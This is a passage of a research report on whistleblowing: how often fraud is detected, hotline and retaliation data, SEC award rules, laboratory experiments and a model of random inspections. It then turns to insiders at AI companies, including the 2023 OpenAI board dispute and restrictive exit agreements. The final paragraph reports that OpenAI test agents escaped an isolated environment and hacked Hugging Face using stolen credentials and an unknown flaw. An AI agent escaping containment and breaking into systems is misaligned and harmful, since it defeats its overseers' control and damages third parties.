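| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share caught normally |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
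| Accounting cases that the SEC pursued | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues combined the first two rows into a best estimate that 33% of frauds were detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They preferred those rows because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but has little chance of finding, say, a secret agreement to fix prices.

They then estimated how common fraud was. In an average month between 1998 and early 2005, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. If a third of frauds came to light, about 10% of these companies were committing fraud, with a range of 7% to 14%.

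This last step is open to question because the 3.4% covers securities fraud of all kinds, for which the researchers estimated that 47% was caught, not 33%. Using 47% gives a total of about 7%. Their reason for using 33% is sensible, since heavier scrutiny probably missed many frauds unrelated to accounting, but this choice assumes that those frauds are as hard to catch as false accounts. Either way, most of the estimates imply that at least half of the misconduct goes undiscovered.

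Together, the two studies suggest that employees rarely expose fraud publicly. Employees exposed 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If only a third of all frauds came to light, employees exposed about 4 in every 100. This estimate is rough and leaves out frauds that a company stopped quietly after an internal complaint. In some of the other 96 cases, an employee probably told a manager to no effect, as Adam Rosendorff did at Theranos, but no one later found a record of it.

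### What fraud examiners report about tips

Most people who report fraud tell their employer, so a study of lawsuits and news articles will miss many of those reports. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases from the investigators who worked on them. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

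Tips led to the detection of 43% of these frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employee tips therefore uncovered roughly 24% of all the frauds, and perhaps more if some anonymous tips came from staff. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) gives similar figures, with tips leading to 43% of detections and employees sending 52% of the tips.

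Most of these frauds were much smaller than those at Enron or Wirecard. The median loss was $104,000. About 90% of the cases involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, for example by submitting false bills. Only 6% involved false financial statements, but those cases had a median loss of $1 million and lasted a median of 24 months. The media were alerted in only 1% of all the cases, so few became public scandals.

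The ACFE also defines occupational fraud as enriching oneself by misusing the employer's resources, which makes the employer the victim. A company that has lost money to a dishonest clerk has good reason to welcome a tip. Theranos and Wirecard raised money by making false claims, so a tip threatened the companies as well as the people running them.

Whistleblowers who reported to a person instead of a hotline most often went first to their direct supervisor (32% of cases). That makes sense if the culprit is a colleague, but not if it is the chief executive.

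Organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting system had a median loss of $100,000 and took a median of 11 months to catch frauds, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Formal systems may well help, but organisations that set them up probably also have better controls in other areas. A hotline could also lower the median loss by bringing in more reports of petty theft, even if it did nothing about the largest frauds.

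### Frauds by owners and executives

The ACFE's cases differ sharply according to the culprit's position.

| Culprit | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Frauds by owners and executives cost nearly ten times as much as those by ordinary employees. They lasted almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much each month. The higher monthly cost is unsurprising, since executives have access to larger sums. The frauds may have lasted longer because leaders can block reports or because staff are afraid to make them. Executives are also better placed to override financial controls and may commit types of fraud that are harder to detect. ACFE's figures do not separate these explanations.

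The true gap in duration may be larger, because a case enters the data only if someone calls in a fraud examiner. A board, a business partner or a government agency might do so when it suspects an executive, but a founder who controls the company is unlikely to hire someone to investigate herself. The owners and executives in the data are therefore mostly people whom someone else had the power to investigate.

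*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), by Vikramaditya Khanna, E. Han Kim and Yao Lu, examined chief executives' influence over the top executives and directors appointed during their tenure. It found that companies with more of these appointees were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. The chief executive was also less likely to lose the job if the fraud came out. Ties from earlier jobs, education or social organisations had no significant effect.

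That last result suggests that appointments matter more than friendship. Someone who owes a senior job to the chief executive may have more to lose by opposing her than someone who went to the same university. A leader can gain this influence without special voting rights if the board lets her choose her colleagues. Enron replaced Jeffrey McMahon as treasurer after he objected to Andrew Fastow's partnerships, which fits this pattern. Nobody can observe undetected frauds, so Khanna, Kim and Lu had to use a statistical model to separate committing fraud from getting caught. This makes their finding on detection less direct than a count of cases.

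The finding about flat hierarchies suggests something similar, because employees far from the top may see less of what executives do, and their complaints must pass through more managers. But Dyck and colleagues measured hierarchy by industry, so they could not tell how a particular company handled its employees' complaints.

None of these studies directly measures whistleblowing under founder control. Khanna, Kim and Lu studied fraud and its detection, but not whether employees reported it. Dyck and colleagues did not sort companies by who held the votes, and the ACFE puts the owner of a small shop in the same category as a hired executive at a multinational. To find out whether founders' voting control makes reports less likely to succeed, a researcher would need records of internal complaints, including those that led nowhere, from companies with and without controlling founders. Companies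 rarely publish such records, and FTX did not keep them.

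## Data, experiments and models on retaliation, protection and rewards

Some records of internal complaints reach researchers through the contractors that run company hotlines. NAVEX Global, the largest of these contractors, gave the accounting professors Stubben and Welch limited access to its files. Their 2020 paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The professors could see each complaint's type, how often managers opened it and how the review ended, but not names or the text of the complaint.

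### What heavier use of a hotline predicts

About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 16% were about business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, and 12% about misuse of company assets. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made hotlines compulsory.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller. If more reports simply reflected more wrongdoing, these companies should have faced more lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of an earlier draft, gives the sizes for lawsuits. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline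 more than five in six companies do. The heavier user had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

The professors think reports lead to fewer lawsuits because managers can fix problems before anyone sues. Well-run companies might also have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits, without the reports preventing the lawsuits. But if serious wrongdoing leads to both more reports and more lawsuits, the true benefit of reporting could be larger than it looks.

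The explanation holds only if the person who reads the report wants to fix the problem, which is doubtful when that person works for the accused. Very few of the two million reports can have been about a chief executive, so an average over all of them is weak evidence about such cases.

Two other findings suggest that hotlines get less use where leaders are more powerful. Use was lower at companies that scored high on an index of entrenchment, which counts provisions that protect managers from shareholders, such as electing only some of the directors each year. It was also lower at companies where more of the reported profit depended on managers' accounting choices, a rough sign of earnings manipulation. The professors could not tell whether managers who manipulate earnings fail to promote the hotline or whether a heavily used hotline discourages manipulation.

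Court files give a much worse picture of internal reporting. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, read the files of 1,335 lawsuits that employees had brought under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who report fraud against the government. In these suits, 897 employees said they had reported the problem to the company first. By their accounts, the company ignored it in 60% of cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an investigation in 6%.

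These employees had mostly told a direct supervisor or top management, and only 2% to 4% of the reports went through a hotline. Some worked for private companies that did not need one. Some hotlines also don't work. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020), a field study cited by Dey and colleagues, found that 20% of 250 companies had obstacles to reporting, such as wrong telephone numbers or broken websites.

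The court files and the hotline records do not really contradict each other, because employees seldom sue a company that has fixed the problem.

### How American retaliation complaints end

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under about two dozen laws and publishes the outcomes for each one. The table shows six-year totals for cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and under AIR21, the aviation law that John Barnett used against Boeing.

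| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 | AIR21, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA finds for the employee | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1.1%) | 13 (2.7%) |
| Settlement | 868 (23.8%) | 156 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 466 (58.0%) | 330 (68.2%) |
| Employee moves the case to federal court | 42 (1.2%) | 89 (11.1%) | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 83 (10.3%) | 60 (12.4%) |
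| Total | 3,649 | 803 | 484 |

OSHA upheld nine complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley in six years. Employees who got anything from the agency's process nearly always got it through a settlement, which compensates them without deciding whether the employer retaliated. This was already the case in fiscal year 2007. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 21% of the complaints closed that year ended favourably for the employee, nearly all through settlements.

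Some complaints are weak or late, and employees can appeal against a dismissal. Employers also have a reason to settle the strongest cases before OSHA rules on them, which would leave few for it to uphold. The low rate of findings for employees therefore doesn't show that 99% of them were mistaken or that OSHA failed 99% of them. But an employee deciding whether to speak can reasonably expect that a formal finding in her favour is very unlikely.

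OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when the agency accepted 3,352 complaints for investigation, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The law firm also described a proposal in the administration's 2027 budget to move 38 of those employees to a new civil rights office, which would take over every retaliation law, including Sarbanes-Oxley, except the one on workplace safety.

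### What reporting costs the employee

Of the employees in the False Claims Act files who had reported internally, 37% said their company had fired them, 16% said it had harassed them and 10% said it had threatened them. Only 20% described no retaliation. People who are suing their employer have a reason to describe its conduct harshly, so Dey and colleagues also looked for evidence from other sources.

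*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* used public records to compare whistleblowers with people of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The records did not include pay, so the paper used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. By this measure, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. A whistleblower who took a much worse job but stayed in the same home would show no loss. Nearly all the measurable loss fell on ordinary employees rather than managers.

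The professors also found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who were out of work for about a year on average. For 52% the next job was at least as good as the old one, and for 10% it was worse. These outcomes are better than many accounts of ruined whistleblowers suggest, but people whose careers have collapsed are probably less likely to keep a profile up to date.

Changes in the cost of dismissal are a better test than surveys of whether fear of these losses keeps people quiet. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez Cavazos, 2021) uses large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, employees sent regulators more complaints about workplace safety. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints can't all have been baseless.

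Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that the effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This is some of the most relevant evidence for companies whose leaders face few checks, although it concerns hazards at individual sites rather than fraud by company leaders. Unemployment benefits also have a practical advantage over the retaliation laws, because dismissed employees can usually collect them without proving that they were dismissed for reporting. But the benefits would be worth little to a senior executive, whose salary is many times larger.

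### Awards and protection under the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower award programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. Someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. If the SEC wins $20 million but collects only $8 million, the award is between $800,000 and $2.4 million. The whistleblower receives no award if the SEC collects nothing, as happened to one person whose help the SEC praised in 2025.

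The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in that fiscal year and denied awards to 275. According to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Trendlines at the CFTC and SEC Whistleblower Programs*, the SEC had awarded $255 million to 47 people the year before, including $98 million shared by two of them. Totals vary widely because a few very large cases dominate them. The coalition, which campaigns for such programmes, also reported that 62% of the recipients in 2024 were company insiders.

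Dodd-Frank protects whistleblowers as well as paying them. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue in federal court without going through OSHA first, and can recover double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously limited this protection to people who had reported to the SEC before the retaliation, because the act's definition of a whistleblower requires a report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not told the SEC, so he could not sue under Dodd-Frank.

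An employee who complains only to the company therefore has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which mainly covers listed companies. Theranos was private, so under the Court's reading, Tyler Shultz's email to Elizabeth Holmes would not have protected him under either act. His anonymous complaint to New York State would also have left him unprotected, because it did not go to the SEC.

The SEC's award rules encourage employees to report internally first, even though employees have weaker legal protection until the SEC receives their report. The SEC can increase an award if the whistleblower used the company's internal channels first. A whistleblower who goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally also keeps the earlier date, so a colleague cannot claim to have been first. An employee who knows about the weaker protection can avoid it by writing to the SEC on the same day they report to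 the company.

Lawyers have a harder time qualifying for awards, because the SEC generally won't pay for information that a company's lawyer learned through privileged communications unless professional rules allow the lawyer to disclose it. Someone in Pav Gill's job at Wirecard might have had no clear right to an award, even with the best evidence in the company.

SEC Rule 21F-17 also bars anyone from taking action to stop a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC used the rule against the engineering company KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without permission from KBR's lawyers. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC did not have to show that the warning had silenced anyone.

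Penalties have since grown. The Anti-Fraud Coalition counted 11 enforcement actions in 2024 for obstructing reports, including one in which J.P. Morgan paid $18 million. The rule also applies to private companies, including founder-controlled firms that have not sold shares to the public. But it would have done little for Shultz and Erika Cheung, whom Theranos's lawyers threatened over conversations with a newspaper. A company can comply by adding a sentence to its contracts that allows reports to the SEC, and still forbid staff from talking to journalists.

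### Experiments on who reports

In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same opportunity to report the same wrongdoing and count how many stay silent, whereas court files rarely include employees who stayed silent. But researchers can't randomly assign employees to work for a fraudulent chief executive.

*To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, describes an experiment with 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam. A stern scientist told each student about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting friends for the study, without mentioning these effects, and left the room. Forms and a mailbox were available for reporting the study to a research ethics committee, and the student could do so anonymously.

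| Response | What 149 students did | What 138 other students predicted they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message as asked | 76.5% | 3.6% |
| Refused but did not report | 14.1% | 31.9% |
| Reported the scientist | 9.4% | 64.5% |

The second group of students had only read a description of the situation. Nearly two thirds of them thought they would report, but only 14 of the 149 students who faced the scientist did. Personality tests did not clearly distinguish those 14 from the rest.

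Reporting was in some ways much easier for these students than it would be for an employee, because they had no job to lose and never had to see the scientist again. But they had only a few minutes to think and no colleagues to consult, whereas Cheung watched machines fail for months before she left Theranos. The 9.4% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many employees would report a fraud. The gap between what people predicted and what they did probably applies better to employees, and it is a reason to distrust company surveys in which most staff say they would speak up.

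In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment on what might persuade more people to report wrongdoing. Participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could make the firm richer at the public's expense by breaking the rules, and employees decided whether to report it. The economists varied whether employees were paid for reporting, whether the public could express a judgement of them, and how much the public knew about the harm.

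Butler and colleagues found that rewards made reporting significantly more likely. They found little sign that payment crowds out better motives, a common worry based on the idea that people who would have reported on principle hold back to avoid looking greedy. Public judgement made employees more likely to report if the public understood the harm and less likely if it didn't.

That result fits some of the earlier cases. Sherron Watkins feared blame from Enron colleagues who had not seen her evidence, and Gill faced many investors who believed in Wirecard. But participants in the experiment knew the possible payoffs in advance and could lose only some of their earnings from one session, while someone who reports a chief executive risks a career and can only guess at the odds. So the direction of the effects is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than their size.

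*Whistle-Blower Protection* (2020), by the economists Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, describes an experiment in which participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. An employer might break the law and might also want to dismiss an unproductive employee. The employee could accuse the employer, truthfully or not, and the prosecutor chose whether to investigate. The economists compared having no legal protection for whistleblowers with two kinds of law. One protected employees who could claim to believe their accusation, and the other protected them only if the facts supported it.

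Belief-based protection produced more truthful reports, but also more false ones, because an unproductive employee could keep their job by making an accusation. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent for employers. Suppose, for example, that prosecutors receive 20 reports, of which 18 are true, and a new law raises this to 60 reports, of which 36 are true. The number of true reports has doubled, but the chance that a given report is true has fallen from 90% to 60%. A prosecutor who investigates only when that chance is above 70% will now ignore all 60 reports.

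Protection based on facts reduced these problems in the laboratory, but it would leave an honest employee unprotected if nobody confirmed the complaint. A strict version of such a law would not have protected the person who wrote to Wirecard's accounting examiners in 2016, because the examiners found no errors. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who reasonably believe what they report, so employers bear some of the risk that a complaint is mistaken.

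### Why acting only on reports exposes the reporter

A regulator can promise not to name a whistleblower and still expose her by inspecting the company. If inspectors visit only after a complaint, the boss can infer from a visit that someone complained.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) presents a mathematical model of whistleblowing under threat of retaliation. It has three participants, for example a regulator, a boss who may break the law, and an employee who knows whether he has. The employee can send the regulator a message but cannot prove what it says. The boss never sees the message, but he sees whether the regulator intervenes, and he can threaten in advance to punish the employee if it does.

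Suppose the boss thinks there is a 10% chance that his employee has reported him. The regulator inspects 60% of the companies it receives a report about and, at random, 20% of the others. Out of 100 such companies, 10 have a report and 6 of those get an inspection. Of the 90 without a report, 18 get one. A boss who sees an inspector arrive knows that he is one of 24, and that an employee reported only 6 of them:

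chance of a report, given an inspection = (10% × 60%) ÷ (10% × 60% + 90% × 20%) = 6% ÷ 24% = 25%

If the regulator drops the random inspections, the second part of the denominator disappears. The probability becomes 6% ÷ 6%, or 100%, so the boss can be certain that a report triggered the inspection.

Random inspections also make the boss's threat less effective. Say he has threatened to fire the employee after any inspection. Without random inspections, an employee who keeps quiet is safe, and one who reports has a 60% chance of being fired. The boss risks little by making this threat, since he never has to carry it out against an employee who obeys him. With random inspections, the quiet employee already has a 20% chance of being fired, so reporting adds only 40 percentage points to her risk instead of 60. The boss must also either fire people who obeyed him or let everyone see that he was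 bluffing.

The regulator gives something up for this, as a few variations on the example show.

| Inspected after a report | Inspected without a report | Boss's estimate that someone reported | Inspections per 100 companies | Of these, prompted by a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 28 | 10 |
| 15% | 5% | 25% | 6 | 1.5 |

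The first and last rows involve the same number of inspections. In the last row, most of them go to companies that nobody complained about, and the regulator ignores 85% of the reports it receives, which may be irresponsible for the companies in question. But the comparison assumes that 10 employees report in every row. If the first policy frightens nine of them into silence, it produces less than one useful inspection per 100 companies. A regulator that responds too readily to information shuts down communication, according to *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*.

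The boss's estimate is the same in the second and fourth rows because it depends on the ratio between the two inspection rates, which is three to one in both. In an earlier version of the work, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) therefore advised that a regulator should first get people to complain and then step up enforcement without changing how much an inspection reveals. In the example, it could begin at 15% and 5% and move to 60% and 20% once employees trusted it. Their method allows for employees with their own reasons to lie. It also means that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of good conduct, because successful threats could equally explain it.

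The 2015 inspection of Theranos had some of this protection by accident, because a routine visit was due anyway. The inspectors' questions could still have identified Cheung as the source. Asking to see a particular room, or a file that only four people have opened, reveals much more about the source than the visit itself does. The model leaves this out, although the same principle suggests asking for many rooms and files.

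A suspicion of 25% may also be enough for a boss who loses little by firing people. If he has four suspects, he could dismiss them all. Random inspections help most when retaliating against the wrong person would hurt the boss, for example because she is hard to replace or would sue. Such a mistake would do relatively little harm to a leader who controls careers and has plenty of money for settlements, as Sam Bankman-Fried did at FTX.

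### Whether awards invite false or late reports

Awards might tempt people to invent accusations, and the SEC's figures give this worry some support. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It also barred five people from the programme for frivolous award claims. But tips are easy to send, and the SEC can learn to recognise two people who send thousands of them. A false tip also earns no money, since the SEC pays only after a successful case. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, false accusers benefited because protection applied whether or not the accusation was true, so the result is a better argument against careless protection than against awards.

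The best direct test of rewards comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Dey and colleagues studied 5,138 of them from 1994 to 2012, a period when three appeals court decisions increased what whistleblowers in some parts of the country could hope to gain. They compared the change in filings there with the change elsewhere, and found that courts covered by the decisions received 6.9% more lawsuits. Justice Department investigations also became 36.5% longer, and the shares of lawsuits that the department joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. This suggests that the additional suits were not mostly baseless, because the department would probably have got rid of baseless suits quickly.

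These results are reassuring but not conclusive. Companies sometimes settle weak claims, and some of the decisions gave them more reason to do so by directly raising the possible penalties. The professors partly addressed this by looking at suits that the government had started without a whistleblower, where the effects were significantly smaller. A False Claims Act suit also takes much more effort than a tip and usually requires a lawyer willing to take it on, so many baseless accusations never reach a court.

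The argument that awards encourage delay is stronger in theory. An award is a percentage of the money the state collects, and a fraud usually grows with time. Suppose an employee could report today and receive 20% of $10 million, or wait a year and receive 20% of $14 million. Waiting would raise her award from $2 million to $2.8 million, but she would get nothing if someone else reported first. She gains on average by waiting if she thinks the chance of that is below about 29%. The SEC can discourage delay by cutting the percentage. At 10%, the later award would be $1.4 million, less than she would get by reporting now.

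In 2025, the SEC granted whistleblower awards in 31 cases and reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had unreasonably delayed reporting. Fear or uncertainty could explain these delays as well as greed could. Some of these people might never have come forward without the prospect of an award.

The typical reward also makes a calculated wait look less attractive. Dey and colleagues estimated that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect about $140,000 on average. They multiplied the 18.5% chance of a settlement by the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's usual share of 20%. That would cover a year out of work at the typical salary of about $50,000, then about 14 years of earning $6,500 less a year. But on the same figures, about four in five whistleblowers get nothing and the rest get around $760,000 after an average wait of four years from filing, so an employee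 with a mortgage might reasonably decide not to take the risk.

When the SEC was designing its programme, companies also objected that employees would take their information straight to the government, leaving the company no chance to fix the problem first. In the False Claims Act data, larger awards had no detectable effect on the share of employees who reported internally first. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, which rules out a large drop. Stubben and Welch found some evidence that supports the companies' concern, as accounting complaints made up a smaller share of hotline reports after Dodd-Frank introduced awards. But that share would also fall if employees began reporting more of everything else.

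Even if awards do divert some reports, that costs the company a useful early warning only when its leaders would have acted on them.

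## Insiders who raised concerns at AI developers

Since 2023, people who worked at leading AI companies have accused their leaders of misleading directors, pressuring departing staff to keep quiet and putting speed before safety. None of these cases is an established fraud like Theranos, and some of the insiders accused nobody of breaking the law. But the insiders had to choose between the same kinds of channels as Erika Cheung and Pav Gill. The leaders' power varied widely between companies.

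### Who can dismiss the chief executive

| Company | Who can dismiss its chief executive | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group, the business | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Anthropic | A board of seven | A trust elects four; shareholders elect the rest, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes |
| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 60% of the votes |
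| xAI | The leaders of SpaceX, its parent company | Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and dominates its votes |
| Google DeepMind | The leaders of Alphabet, its parent company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have just over half of Alphabet's votes |

Meta and xAI are closest to Theranos. Zuckerberg can replace directors who oppose him, as Holmes could. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in early 2026, and SpaceX's stock market listing that June concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so an employee could report its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to people who do not depend on him. A report about Alphabet's leaders would be harder to pursue if Page and Brin supported them.

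Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced parts of its share structure to those two founders, but no single founder controls Anthropic. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each has one vote on how to use it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three of the others to agree with him.

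A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, those four could dismiss Amodei even if every founder objected. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* named Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the trust, as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. An employee who wrote to them would reach directors who did not owe their seats to the founders.

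The founders still have a good deal of influence. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reported that before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's three directors therefore could not have outvoted the other three without his help.

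OpenAI's foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, nearly all the same people sat on both boards, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. Economic Security California, an advocacy group, has urged the state's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI.

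### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, gave the outside directors evidence about Altman. Sutskever later testified in a lawsuit Musk brought that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Many of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

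Formally, OpenAI's board was unusually well placed to act on such a report. A non-profit controlled the business, and Altman had no special voting rights. Four of the six directors wanted to dismiss him, which gave them a majority. On 17 November they removed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Theranos's directors never carried out their 2008 decision to remove Holmes, because they let her talk them out of it.

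The board had the authority to dismiss a chief executive, but it could not make employees stay. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Others may have thought the board was wrong. Sutskever himself signed the employees' letter and, as 24 Kanal's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* noted, said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

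The directors' secrecy made matters worse. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they had feared that Altman would undermine them if he learned of their plan. They gave Microsoft almost no warning and did not explain their evidence to the staff afterwards, so employees had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to examine the accusation against him. In the laboratory experiment by Butler and colleagues, a public that didn't understand the harm discouraged people from reporting it. At OpenAI, employees who hadn't seen the evidence helped reverse the board's response to a report.

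The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

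WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, a much wider inquiry than the one Vinson & Elkins conducted at Enron. But its conclusion does not settle whether Sutskever's accusations were true, because Altman could have misled directors without doing anything that required them to dismiss him. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale dealt with particular claims.

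Sutskever kept his title but reportedly never returned to his duties, and he left in May 2024. It is hard to call this retaliation without knowing how much of it was his choice.

### Exit agreements that put earned shares at risk

Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned the same week and wrote publicly that products had taken priority over OpenAI's safety culture. But John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that August, said OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

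Few other former employees criticised the company so openly, possibly because of the terms on which they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

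When some people who had complained left FTX, the company offered them new money. OpenAI's contracts instead threatened equity that employees already regarded as theirs. Those who had worked there longer, and probably knew more, had more to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and had Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they showed that the threat went beyond a single sentence in one form. Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released them from their promises.

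Piper's reporting was decisive, and documents from former employees made it hard to deny. OpenAI also had to recruit and retain the kind of people the contracts threatened. Employees' support had brought Altman back in 2023, so he had good reason to keep it.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

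OpenAI had meanwhile set up a safety committee on its board. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called it a public relations effort and objected that Altman was a member, which meant he would help judge warnings about his own decisions. He left the committee that September.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and seek its permission before giving information to federal regulators. If true, this would closely resemble the conduct for which the SEC penalised KBR. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

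In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to move control from its non-profit to a profit-making company, ABC News reported in *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. Unlike most readers of an open letter, the two officials had power over the non-profit's assets. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control. The former employees may have helped bring this about, but labour leaders, charities and Musk were also pressing OpenAI.

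### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

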